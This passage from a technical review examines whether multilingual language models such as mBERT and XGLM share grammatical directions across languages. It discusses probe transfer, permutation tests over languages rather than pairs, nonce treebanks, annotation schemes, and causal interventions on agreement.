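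A badly fitted probe contains some arbitrary directions, which would lower its transfer scores and widen the angles between its subspace and those of other probes even if all eleven languages shared the same syntactic subspace. But the same correlations would appear if mBERT represented languages unlike its European majority less well and in a different way. Since probe quality and grammatical difference are correlated in this sample, their effects cannot be separated using these scores.

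Rahbar examined this problem in October 2026 using the agreement classifiers for XGLM-1.7B, one for each of seventeen languages. Each classifier had to distinguish sentences like "the dogs sleep" from sentences like "the dogs sleeps", using only the verb's vector in the model's middle layer.

Transfer fell as the syntactic distance between the languages in URIEL increased, with a correlation of −.66. The classifiers' accuracy on their own languages also fell as a language's average distance from the other sixteen increased, with a correlation of −.74. This accuracy ranged from 90.1% in Finnish to 37.5% in Hindi, and Arabic (49.7%), Turkish (49.3%) and Urdu (43.3%) were also below the 50% expected from guessing. Weaker transfer between dissimilar languages could therefore come from poorer classifiers rather than from the model sharing less between those languages.

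The last four classifiers have learned nothing that could transfer, yet they supply 64 of the 272 cross-language scores. The Hindi result is so far below chance that Rahbar suspects a fault, such as reversed labels or a misidentified verb. Leaving Hindi out hardly changes the correlations. The amount of classifier training data doesn't explain the weak results, because sixteen of the languages had 180 training pairs each, and Basque, with only 163, reached 75.5%. Rahbar could not determine whether the cause was the amount of text XGLM was trained on, how it splits words, or how the languages mark agreement.

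Without the four languages, the correlation between distance and transfer weakens to −.47, so distance accounts for 22% of the variation instead of 43%. These languages are also among the five most distant from the rest, so removing them narrows the range of distances, which weakens a correlation whatever the quality of the classifiers. The drop therefore doesn't show that bad classifiers produced half of the original effect.

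To see why, suppose that accuracy falls along a straight line of slope $b$, with a scatter of $\sigma$ around the line, and that the distances have a standard deviation of $s$. The correlation $r$ then satisfies

$$r^2=\frac{b^2s^2}{b^2s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If the true relation between distance and transfer keeps the same slope and scatter, reducing the spread of distances by about 40% is enough to weaken the correlation from −.66 to −.47.

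The natural control is to remove four equally distant languages whose classifiers work. This sample has no such set, because even the four most distant languages with working classifiers are closer to the rest than the four whose classifiers failed. Of the 2,380 possible sets of four languages, only three others are at least as distant as the failed set. Removing each in turn gives correlations of −.33, −.46 and −.48, but three cases are too few to draw a conclusion. Rahbar therefore concludes only that this sample cannot separate the effect of distance from that of classifier quality. A better sample would include distant languages with good classifiers and close languages with poor ones.

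### Steering one language with another's direction

Rahbar also tested whether the classifiers' directions affect what the model predicts. While XGLM processed a sentence in one language, Rahbar added the direction learned from another language to the model's vectors. Rahbar then measured how much this increased the model's preference for the grammatical sentence, compared with adding a random direction of the same size.

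A language's own direction increased the log-probability margin by 6.21 on average, and another language's direction increased it by 2.85. An increase of 2.85 multiplies the ratio between the two sentences' probabilities by about 17. Directions from other languages increased the margin more than the random ones did in 223 of the 272 pairs, and the average difference was positive for all seventeen source languages.

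Those seventeen include the four whose classifiers had failed, which is odd. The failed classifiers' directions may contain some information that the accuracy scores missed, or random directions may be too weak a comparison. Rahbar acknowledges that word vectors may hardly vary along a random direction. Directions from classifiers trained on shuffled labels would be a stricter control.

The advantage seemed to shrink with the distance between the languages, but the correlation was only −.22, and its p-value rose from .0006 to .155 when Rahbar counted languages instead of language pairs. The link to distance was no longer distinguishable from chance, although steering itself still worked.

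### Counting languages instead of pairs

The two p-values differ because pairs of languages are not independent observations. Suppose an experiment covers three similar languages, A, B and C, and an unusual one, D.

| Pairs | Distance | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| A–B, A–C, B–C | 0.1 | 80 |
| A–D, B–D, C–D | 0.5 | 60 |

Distance and transfer are perfectly correlated over the six pairs. If the scores were unrelated to the distances, the three low scores would fall on the three distant pairs by chance in 1 of 20 arrangements, so a permutation test gives a p-value of .05.

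The three low scores all involve one language, D, so they are evidence of one unusual language rather than three independent observations. D's probe may be poor, which would lower its transfer scores with every other language. The right test shuffles the language names and keeps each language's scores together. The poor performer is then equally likely to be A, B, C or D, so it coincides with the most distant language in 1 of 4 cases, and the p-value is .25.

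With one such language among seventeen, shuffling pairs would give a p-value near zero, while shuffling languages would give about 1 in 17. Shuffling languages still treats them as interchangeable, which overstates the significance of the result when some are closely related, such as Hindi and Urdu.

Across the full set of seventeen languages, transfer falls as distance increases. This correlation passes the stricter test, since none of 10,000 shuffles produced one as strong. It is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although it may partly reflect the quality of the classifiers.

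Several correlations from work on mBERT are open to the same objection, that they reuse the same languages and so their data points are not independent. Chi and colleagues averaged the correlation between subspace angles and transfer over eleven target languages, but the same eleven probes appear in every ranking, so one poor probe affects them all. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared their probes with a full parser on 169 combinations of the same thirteen languages. Xu, Gui and colleagues compared mBERT's distances with linguistic ones using pairs drawn from a small set of languages. The objection applies less to Ahmad and colleagues' correlation between word order and parsing because each of their 30 target languages appears only once, always with English as the source, though many of those languages are related.

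The objection makes these correlations less certain but does not show that they are wrong. The full tables of angles and transfer scores for the eleven languages in mBERT are public, so anyone could run the stricter test without training another probe.

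## Whether the probe reads grammar, word meaning or word distance

Languages can share a subspace that isn't syntactic. In "The chef cooked the soup", a probe could link "soup" to "cooked" because soup is something people cook, or because the two words are close together. Both clues would also work in French. Chi and colleagues pointed in 2020 to evidence that mBERT gives similar words in similar sentences roughly matching vectors across languages. A probe that learned to associate cooking with soup in English could therefore use that association to link "cuisiner" and "soupe". The use of UD trees could also exaggerate the sharing, since UD's rules are meant to make the trees of different languages look alike.

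### Sentences made of pseudowords

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested probes on sentences stripped of most word meaning. In the English Web Treebank's test sentences, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing. Each pseudoword had a regular English ending and replaced a word with the same detailed part of speech, so the syntax trees stayed the same. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

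Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used two probes, the usual structural probe and a perceptron probe. They scored the structural probe by DSpr. They scored the perceptron probe by UUAS because its training adjusts distances only until the spanning tree is correct. The perceptron probe's score fell by an average of 15.4 points on pseudowords across the three models. With BERT, it still scored 20.4 points higher than a probe that had only static word vectors and word positions.

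The structural probe started with a smaller lead. One baseline ignores the words and predicts the links that are most common in sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from .078 to .037, and RoBERTa's from .074 to .017. The baseline scores the same on both versions of the text, so BERT's correlation fell by only .041, which is 53% of its lead because the lead was small. GPT-2 fell to .580, just below the left-to-right chain at .584.

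A word-blind baseline can do this well partly because five words can form only 125 different unlabelled trees, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and UD's labels raises the number to over a billion. Chi and colleagues did not compare mBERT with this baseline.

However, pseudowords remove more than meaning, because the models had never seen them and may not have recognised which were nouns and which were verbs. The probes had also been fitted only on real words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell therefore drew no conclusion about how much syntax the models encode. They argued that a fair test would also fit the probes on pseudoword sentences, but they had too few pseudowords to do this.

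### Nonsense with real words in five languages

*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* describes a gentler test that uses real words in nonsensical combinations. The researchers replaced the nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian treebanks. Each replacement had to appear elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same relations to its dependents. "The dog chased the cat" could become "The idea painted the bridge" but not "The idea slept the bridge", since "slept" does not take an object. Databases of word forms supplied the right endings, and rules for each language handled details such as the choice between "a" and "an". Native speakers checked samples, and the researchers revised the rules two or three times.

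They then fitted DepProbe, the labelled tree probe, on ordinary sentences in each language and tested it on both versions of the test sentences. The table shows their 2024 results as the percentage of words attached to the right head. mGPT is a multilingual decoder with 24 layers.

| Language | Nonce sentences judged grammatical | mBERT, original | mBERT, nonce | Fall | mGPT, original | mGPT, nonce | Fall |
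|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | not tested | 63.1 | 55.8 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 46.9 | 12.6 |
| English | 78% | 74.2 | 70.4 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 53.4 | 5.5 |
| French | 87% | 76.0 | 71.6 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 63.4 | 6.2 |
| German | 73% | 84.4 | 81.0 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 77.4 | 6.8 |
| Russian | not tested | 75.4 | 72.2 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 70.2 | 5.4 |

With mBERT, the probes kept 88% of their accuracy in Arabic and 94% to 96% in the other four languages. With mGPT, they kept 79% in Arabic and 91% to 93% elsewhere. The researchers suggest that mGPT loses more because its vectors draw only on the preceding words.

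Some of the loss may come from faulty sentences. Judges checked the grammar of only 30 French, 39 English and 153 German sentences, and more than a quarter of the German ones failed. The method still does much better than an earlier one that matched only parts of speech and inflection, where 36% of the English sentences passed, about 10% of the German and none of the French. Since nobody judged the Arabic sentences, the large Arabic loss could mean that the probe depends more on meaning in Arabic or that the Arabic sentences are worse.

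The test still lets a probe use the role a word usually has, such as a noun that is usually a subject, because every replacement has already appeared in the same role. But these usual roles cannot explain most of the accuracy. The researchers also fitted probes to mBERT's input vectors, which contain no context, and to untrained models. Even on nonce sentences, the probes on trained models were at least 15.9 points better than these baseline probes at finding both the right head and the right label.

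RoBERTa and GPT-2 each lost only 3.6 points on English nonce sentences, though the models were smaller than the versions Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used. The probes and scores also differ, but the small loss suggests that unfamiliar words caused much of the 15.4-point drop in the pseudoword test. Diego-Simón and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that a word's predictability in context made little difference to whether a probe found its links.

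Word meaning still affects how well a probe recovers different relations. Vigneaux and colleagues found that relations with more diverse heads are harder to recover, and the result hardly changed when they measured diversity with the models' own vectors instead of separate word vectors. This is compatible with the small losses on nonce sentences, because swapping one verb for another changes the combination of words but leaves the variety of heads in the relation much the same.

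### Nonsense in another language

In all these tests, the probe was fitted and tested on the same language. No published study appears to have fitted a tree probe on one language and tested it on nonce sentences in another, though the materials exist. Arabic, English, French and German have nonce treebanks and are among the eleven languages that Chi and colleagues studied, which gives twelve source-target pairs.

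In 2020, the English probe found 70.0% of the links in French, compared with 61.2% for the stronger baseline. Repeating the test on nonce French could help show what the shared directions encode. If the English probe lost about as much accuracy as a French one and stayed well ahead of the baseline, the shared directions would encode structure that does not depend on sensible combinations of words. If the English probe lost its lead over the baseline while the French one kept most of its accuracy, the shared directions would encode mostly word associations, and French would have its own directions for the rest.

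The nearest available evidence comes from *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, which trained classifiers on English sentences and on copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The classifiers were much worse than the language models' sentence probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones when both were grammatical. This suggests that the classifiers respond more to grammar than to meaning.

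The English classifiers also worked, to varying degrees, in six other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, the chance that a grammatical sentence scored higher than an ungrammatical one ranged from 65% in Russian to 83% in Swedish, where guessing gives 50%. Ranking by sentence probability gave 47% to 66%. With the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the classifiers reached 57% to 68%. But the plausibility tests were all in English, so the experiment doesn't show that the part that transfers is independent of meaning.

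### A preference for nearby words

Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson (2015), in *Large-scale evidence of dependency length minimization in 37 languages*, found that grammatically linked words are closer together than chance would predict in all the languages they studied. The tendency is weaker in some of them, including Japanese, Korean and Turkish, according to MIT News. Word distance is therefore a useful clue for a probe in almost any language.

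Diego-Simón and colleagues used 80,000 artificial sentences to measure how much English probes favour nearby words. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", they varied the number of words between subject and verb. A distance of three words lowered the probes' accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points.

Nested clauses separate the effects of word distance and tree depth. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the link between "fox" and "protects" is the deepest in the tree, but the words are adjacent. The link between "mouse" and "moves" is the shallowest and spans the most words. The probes did better on the inner links, so distance mattered more than depth. Depth still had an effect. In sentences like "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", every subject is next to its verb, yet accuracy tended to fall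 with depth, recovering somewhat for the last clause.

A single noun between a subject and its verb can cause a probe to make errors. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe, which also predicts labels, often linked "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat". Wrong parses outnumbered correct ones, though BERT-large did somewhat better than the decoders. The probe made more mistakes when the two nouns had the same number, as here, than when one was singular and the other plural. The words are equally far apart in both cases, so the probe must also pick up something related to agreement.

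Despite these errors, the probes did far better than a baseline that used only the distance between words. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest the bias may come from the training treebank, where links between adjacent words dominate. It could also arise because the model encodes trees in a way no linear map can recover, or because the model itself gets some sentences wrong.

Chen and Chin's probes placed an embedded subject closer to its verb after "think" than after "see". Word distance cannot explain this difference, because the subject and verb are adjacent in both questions. The effects were modest, at roughly 5% to 20% of the probes' distance between the two words.

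### How a preference for nearness could transfer

mBERT adds a vector for each word's position to its input, and it uses the same position vectors for every language. If traces of them remain in the middle layers, a probe fitted on English could learn to read positions there, and the same directions would work in French without any shared grammar.

An experiment with tiny BERT models suggests that shared positions help models align languages. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, trained models on a simplified English Bible and a copy with different token IDs. They scored how well the models' vectors could match words and sentences across the two versions, with 1 as a perfect score. Giving each version its own position vectors lowered the score from .70 to .30, and reversing the word order in one version lowered it to .01. They didn't test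 tree probes, so the experiment doesn't show whether transferred probes rely on position.

A probe that reads nothing but position has a clear limit. Suppose that its output for the word at position $p$ is a single number, $ap$. The squared distance between two words is then

$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2=a^2(p_i-p_j)^2 .$$

If a probe's distance between two words depends only on how many words separate them, and grows with that number, adjacent words are always closest and the spanning tree is the left-to-right chain. Such a probe would therefore get the same UUAS as the chain, which 104 of the 110 transferred probes beat.

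The 2020 scores also give a minimum for the share of longer links a probe found. The chain contains every link between adjacent words and no others. In French, these make up 46.4% of all links, and the probe fitted on the other ten languages found 76.4% of all links. Even if it found every link between adjacent words, the remaining 30.0 points must come from longer links, which make up 53.6% of the total. It therefore found at least 56% of the longer links. The table gives this minimum for each language.

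| Language | Links between non-adjacent words | Found by the language's own probe, at least | Found by a probe fitted on the other ten, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 54.6% | 70% | 59% |
| German | 57.2% | 71% | 56% |
| French | 53.6% | 65% | 56% |
| Spanish | 55.4% | 63% | 56% |
| Latvian | 53.0% | 57% | 50% |
| English | 58.5% | 66% | 47% |
| Finnish | 49.9% | 53% | 41% |
| Indonesian | 44.8% | 43% | 35% |
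| Arabic | 42.9% | 37% | 31% |
| Farsi | 47.4% | 38% | 23% |
| Chinese | 55.8% | 40% | 13% |

The true shares are higher if the probes missed any links between adjacent words. For most of the languages, something besides a preference for nearby words must have transferred. For Chinese, the minimum is so low that such a preference could explain much more of the scores.

A probe could still find more links by combining nearness with parts of speech. Linking each article to the next noun and each verb to the nearest noun would find many longer links, and it would work in any language with a similar word order. This rule is a rough kind of grammar, but it does not require the model to have worked out the structure of the sentence. It would also link "moves" to "cat", which is the mistake Diego-Simón and colleagues observed. Testing an English probe on French versions of their sentences would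 show whether more than this rough rule transfers.

### Trees designed to match

The probe learns the annotation scheme of the trees it is trained on. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly where possible and attaches prepositions and auxiliary verbs to them. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) explain that this makes trees more parallel between languages that use separate words and languages that use endings to express the same thing.

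"The child plays in the garden" is "Lapsi leikkii puutarhassa" in Finnish, where the ending "-ssa" means "in". In UD, "plays" is one link from "garden", and "leikkii" is one link from "puutarhassa". An alternative scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), makes the preposition the head of its phrase, so "plays" is linked to "in", and "in" to "garden". The English distance becomes 2, while the Finnish distance remains 1. A single probe for both languages therefore has to fit equal distances under UD and unequal ones under SUD.

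Kulmizev and colleagues fitted structural probes to mBERT with both kinds of tree in 13 languages and measured how many words got the right head. On average, the probes scored 3 points higher on UD trees at layer 7 and 4 points higher with a weighted average of all layers. The difference varied greatly between languages. In the table, tree height is the number of links from the root to the deepest word, averaged over sentences.

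| Language | Prepositions and postpositions, share of words | Tree height, UD | Tree height, SUD | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25% | 4.40 | 8.18 | UD, by 10 points or more |
| Italian | 14% | 4.21 | 6.28 | UD, by 10 points or more |
| Chinese | 5% | 4.30 | 6.56 | UD |
| Basque | 2% | 3.49 | 4.18 | SUD |
| Finnish | 2% | 3.42 | 4.22 | Neither clearly |
| Turkish | 3% | 3.01 | 3.37 | Neither clearly |
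| Korean | 2% | 3.86 | 4.07 | Neither clearly |

The probe's preference for UD may mean that mBERT, like UD, treats content words as heads, but it could also come from the shape of the trees. UD's advantage was larger in languages where SUD increased the average tree height more, with a correlation of .82. Since probes do worse on deep structures, UD's flatter trees may simply be easier to probe. SUD trees are not harder to learn in general, because parsers that retrained mBERT did almost equally well with both schemes (89.9% and 89.6%). Word distance doesn't explain the preference either, because links are slightly longer in UD on average, which should favour SUD.

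These results limit what "universal" can mean in the title of Chi and colleagues' paper. UD did not create the shared subspace, because an untrained copy of mBERT does much worse on the same trees. But UD defines the distances that the probes were trained to predict, and its definitions tend to make those distances agree across languages. mBERT represents this particular description of syntax along partly shared directions, and a different description might fit individual languages as well but transfer less.

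Kulmizev and colleagues fitted and tested their probes within each language, so their results do not show how using SUD would affect transfer between languages. Repeating the 2020 transfer experiments with SUD trees would show this. English and Spanish both use prepositions, so transfer between them should still work with SUD trees if their grammar is shared. A large drop in transfer between English and Finnish would mean that this transfer had depended on UD treating prepositions like case endings.

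## Whether models use shared grammatical directions

Even if a probe detects only grammatical information, the model may not use that information. Suppose that one coordinate of a noun's vector is 1 for subjects and 0 for objects, and that every later layer multiplies this coordinate by zero. A probe would identify subjects perfectly from this coordinate, perhaps in many languages, but changing it would not affect the model's predictions.

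A probe's linear map may also miss aspects of the vectors that do influence mBERT. Chi and colleagues gave this warning in 2020 and made no causal claim for their probes.

### Probe accuracy and grammatical behaviour

If models rely on the trees that probes read, models with more readable trees might be better at grammar. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in English in 2025 by comparing probe scores with results on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. One pair contrasts "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" with the same sentence ending in "donates". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 13 grammatical phenomena.

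For each of their 32 models, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a structural probe, an orthogonal probe and a probe that picks out each word's head. They then used a regression across the models to test whether probe scores on BLiMP's grammatical sentences predicted accuracy on its minimal pairs.

| Probe | Predicted gain in BLiMP accuracy for 10 more points of probe score | p-value | Variation explained (adjusted) |
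|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1.3 points | .117 | 4.9% |
| Orthogonal | 1.3 points | .157 | 3.5% |
| Head word | 0.0 points | .998 | None |

None of the three relations is statistically significant. Among the 13 separate phenomena, only agreement between a pronoun such as "themselves" and its antecedent gave a significant result, and only for the first two probes. The models were nearly perfect on these pairs, so there was little variation to explain. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a control probe that estimates how similar two words are in meaning, and it predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. A probe that doesn't measure syntax can therefore still show an isolated correlation with grammatical behaviour.

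They also looked at individual sentences. To choose between "donate" and "donates", a model should need the link between the verb and "guests". But in three of the four difficult sets they examined, the probe finding the crucial link matched the model solving the pair only 40% to 60% of the time in most models. Unrelated outcomes would agree about as often. If a probe found the link in 60% of sentences and the model independently solved 60% of the pairs, both would succeed in 36% of cases and both would fail in 16%, so they would agree in 52%.

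Agarwal and colleagues go too far in arguing that this failure to predict behaviour pre-empts the question of whether models use what probes find. The models' overall BLiMP accuracies range only from roughly 78% to 86%, which makes any relation hard to detect with 32 data points. A probe can also misidentify a link that the model processes correctly. The results do show that a high UUAS is a poor guide to how well a model handles grammar. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison across languages, although Agarwal and colleagues point to a suitable benchmark, MultiBLiMP, which has over 128,000 agreement pairs in 101 languages.

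### Changing one direction to change the verb

A more direct test is to change a vector inside the model, let the remaining layers run and see whether the prediction changes. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues did this across languages in August 2026, in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. For agreement between subject and verb, the procedure is as follows:

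1. The model reads "The men near the cabinet", which should lead it to predict "are". The researchers record its vector $s$ at one word and one layer.
2. The model reads "The man near the cabinet", which should lead it to predict "is". Its vector at the same place is $b$.
3. The researchers change $b$'s position along a single direction $a$ to match that of $s$. They leave everything perpendicular to $a$ as it was.
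4. The later layers continue from the altered vector. The intervention succeeds if the model now favours "are".

If $a$ has length 1, the altered vector is

$$b' = b + \bigl(a^\top (s-b)\bigr)\,a .$$

For example, let $a$ be (0.6, 0.8), $b$ be (2, 1) and $s$ be (−1, 0). The positions of $b$ and $s$ along $a$ are 2.0 and −0.6, so the intervention moves $b$ by −2.6 along $a$, to (0.44, −1.08). Its position along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) stays at −1.0.

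The researchers find $a$ by gradient descent, keeping the model's parameters fixed and adjusting only $a$ until the swap makes the model predict the other sentence's verb. This method, called Distributed Alignment Search, selects a direction by its effect on the output rather than by how well it reveals a tree, as a structural probe does. Boguraev and colleagues learned a separate direction for every layer and word position, and tested each on 100 new sentence pairs.

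Researchers studied three constructions. In the third, "what" stands for the object of "saw", so the sentence can end after the verb, while the version with "that" still needs an object.

| Construction | Languages | English example |
|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | 12 | "The man near the cabinet is" / "The men near the cabinet are" |
| Pronoun gender | 13 | "James lied because he" / "Mary lied because she" |
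| Object extraction | 7 | "I know that she saw the" / "I know what she saw." |

The fifteen languages are Bulgarian, Chinese, Dutch, English, Farsi, French, Galician, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian and Spanish. Some constructions don't exist in a comparable form in every language. Chinese, for instance, has no grammatical number.

All four models are decoders. mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and tiny-aya-base (3.4 billion) are explicitly multilingual, while the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 are not. All four could handle the sentences, with accuracy of at least 90% in 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and construction. Accuracy fell below 80% only once, for the smaller Llama model on Bulgarian agreement.

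### Applying the direction to another language

To test whether English and Italian share a direction, the researchers keep the $a$ they learned from English but take $b$ and $s$ from the Italian "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" ("The man near the table") and "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola" ("The men near the table"). If the swap changes the predicted verb from "è" to "sono", the direction that controls number in English also controls it in Italian.

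Boguraev and colleagues compared this transfer with two controls. The first used the same sentences but measured the effect on unrelated words, such as "dog" and "give" instead of "is" and "are". A direction for grammatical number should not affect the choice between "dog" and "give". The second applied the direction to a different construction, for example using a number direction on pronoun gender.

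Transfer across languages was significantly stronger than both controls for every construction, model and word position tested. This is stronger evidence than success within one language. Some success in English is expected because training adjusts $a$ until it changes the English verb, but training does not optimise $a$ for Italian. A random direction would rarely work, since in a space of 2,000 dimensions it captures on average only 1/2,000 of the squared difference between two vectors.

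The word at which the swap works best also depends on the layer. In early layers it is an early word, such as the subject noun, in middle layers a word in between, and in late layers the last word before the prediction. We would expect this if the model carries the subject's number forward to where it makes the prediction.

This kind of transfer does not show that plural is at the same end of the direction in both languages. Replacing $a$ with $-a$ leaves the formula unchanged, so the swap would also work if plural were at the positive end in English and the negative end in Italian.

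Moving a model's activations along a direction tests whether the model uses that direction. Rahbar found that adding one language's agreement direction helped in other languages, though the benefit had no reliable link to the distance between the languages. Graichen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) changed whether Gemma 2B predicted a singular or plural verb in Spanish by moving its activations in the direction of the English ones.

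### Grammar or translation

The templates use similar words in every language, so a direction might connect translations such as "is" and "è" without representing number in general. Boguraev and colleagues tested this by measuring the effect on grammatical words that had not appeared in training, such as "has" and "have". For number agreement, transfer across languages still exceeded both controls.

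For object extraction, transfer to new words exceeded the control that used other constructions, but in most comparisons it did not significantly exceed the control with unrelated words. Boguraev and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the small number of languages and to dividing the scores by a very high within-language result. They could not run the test for pronoun gender because no other pair of words could reliably replace "he" and "she" in all the languages. The evidence that the shared directions are abstract is therefore good for number but weak for object extraction and pronoun gender.

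Boguraev and colleagues also argue that a direction based on translation would not transfer better between grammatically similar languages. This argument is less convincing, since such languages often also share more words.

### Which languages share the most

The researchers measured the effect of grammatical similarity by fitting a regression at each of three word positions per construction. The table shows how much the intervention's effect changes when the distance between two languages in URIEL's syntactic features increases by one standard deviation.

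| Construction | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | −0.58 (subject) | −0.56 (preposition) | −0.43 (second noun) |
| Pronoun gender | −0.46 (name) | −0.32 (verb) | −0.50 ("because") |
| Object extraction | −0.54 ("that" or "what") | −0.78 (subject) | −1.04 (verb) |

All nine coefficients are negative and highly significant. The regression also gives each model, source language and target language its own average level, so a language with a badly fitted direction, which transfers poorly to every other language, influences the result less than it would in a simple correlation over pairs. However, the regression assumes that distance has the same effect for every language, so the p-values may still be too small.

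Boguraev and colleagues expected smaller models to share more, because they have less room for separate mechanisms. Model size had no significant effect by itself, but at three of the nine positions distance mattered slightly more in larger models. Distance explained the pattern better than language family did. Romance, Germanic and Slavic languages each tended to group, but the groups overlapped considerably.

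It is unclear which kind of similarity is responsible. Languages that are close in URIEL also tend to share more tokens, more cognates and more features in the Grambank catalogue, and there were too few languages to separate the effects of these correlated measures. Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, since transfer between languages with different scripts also exceeded the controls.

Some languages act as hubs, with a lot of transfer both to and from other languages. Boguraev and colleagues examined these hubs in mGPT, the only one of the four models with public training data. They gave each language a hub score by averaging its transfer in both directions.

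| Correlation between | Number agreement | Pronoun gender | Object extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving and receiving | .70 | .89 | .44 |
| Hub score and closeness to the other languages | .59 | .85 | .75 |
| Hub score and amount of training text | .23 | .72 | .20 |

Boguraev and colleagues conclude that hubs depend on grammatical similarity rather than the amount of training text. This holds for two of the constructions, but for pronoun gender, which has the most languages, the correlation with training text is also high. They call these results suggestive because each construction covers only 7 to 13 languages. Closeness also depends on which languages are sampled. Six of the fifteen are Romance, so any Romance language will be close to many others.

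The experiment is also limited because all its sentences come from templates, which differ from natural text. The interventions show that grammatical number matters, but they don't show the full mechanism that handles it. Boguraev and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which has a dual as well as a singular and plural. An English number direction might transfer poorly to Arabic for that reason, but the experiment could not show how the model represents the dual.

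### Features found with sparse autoencoders

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used a different method, sparse autoencoders, to search for shared directions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's vectors as weighted sums of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. They trained one on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and another on the middle layer of Aya-23-8B, using mostly English text.

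They then trained classifiers to detect concepts such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. For each concept and language, they estimated which 32 features influenced the classifier most. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in the two models, although Llama 3 learned mainly from English and Aya from a deliberately multilingual mixture.

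When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the classifiers for Llama 3 fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. These results show which features the classifiers depend on, but the model itself might not use the same ones.

To test whether such features affect the model's behaviour, Brinkmann and colleagues set a single feature to an unusually high or low value while Llama-3-8B translated between English, French, German and Turkish. The same feature could often change one of tense, number or gender in translations into different languages, usually without changing the other two. They chose each feature by hand and adjusted the strength until it worked. Some interventions failed or produced nonsense.

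Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some features with a large effect on a classifier had no similar effect on the text the model produced. They did not measure how often this happened, but it is a simple example of how information that can be read from a model may differ from the information the model uses.

Boguraev and colleagues avoided sparse autoencoders because other researchers had found that they can produce interpretable features even from untrained models, and that these features change from one training run to the next. The two studies therefore have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement on shared number directions more convincing.

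### From single features to whole trees

These experiments show that recent decoders use some grammatical directions in several languages, but not that mBERT or any other model uses the subspace that a structural probe finds. A number direction influences whether the model chooses "is" or "are", while the probe's subspace represents the distance between every pair of words in a sentence's syntax tree. The subject is always the first noun in the agreement templates, so a model could carry that noun's number to the verb without representing a tree.

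The evidence about grammatical number in mBERT is only indirect. de Varda and Marelli (2023), in *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax*, trained classifiers to detect agreement errors in English, French, German, Hebrew and Russian, then ranked the 768 coordinates of a layer by their weight in each classifier. If the rankings were unrelated, two languages would share about 13 of their top 100 coordinates. In mBERT they shared 25 on average when subject and verb were adjacent and 28 when they were far apart. The overlap was larger in XLM-R. But removing the most important shared coordinate changed the classifiers' accuracy by less than 0.3 points, and de Varda and Marelli did not test whether removing it affected the models' own predictions.

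The closest experiment on tree distances is in English. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used sentences with two possible trees, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. They took the word vectors from one layer of BERT-large and adjusted them until a distance probe predicted one of the two trees, then ran the remaining layers to predict the missing word.

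Adjusting the vectors towards the syntax tree for "were" made plural verbs more likely, especially in the middle layers. A second set of sentences gave a similar result. Adjustments made with a probe for depth in the tree had no consistent effect, which suggests that BERT uses something closer to distances between words than to depth.

The same experiment had little effect on a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. Probes could recover syntax trees from that model very accurately, and the adjustments changed the predicted trees as intended, but the answers hardly depended on which tree the researchers chose. Syntax may therefore have little influence on a model's output even when probes can recover it accurately.

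Even the positive result does not show that BERT uses the syntactic subspace. The clearest effects came from a three-layer probe, which is not restricted to a subspace. The linear probe's effects were weaker, and the adjustments may have spread outside its subspace. Tucker and colleagues made them with Adam, an optimisation method that rescales each coordinate separately and so can move a vector out of the subspace. Plain gradient steps would have stayed inside it, because they change each vector only by combinations of the rows of $B$.

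Connecting this work with the transfer of probes would require changing the tree in one language using a probe fitted on another. For example, the French phrase "l'ami des voisins qui ___ là" ("the friend of the neighbours who ___ there") has two possible trees. The missing verb is "est" if the friend is there and "sont" if the neighbours are. One could move mBERT's vectors for this phrase within the subspace of an English probe until the predicted tree connects the relative clause to "voisins", then check whether "sont" becomes more likely.

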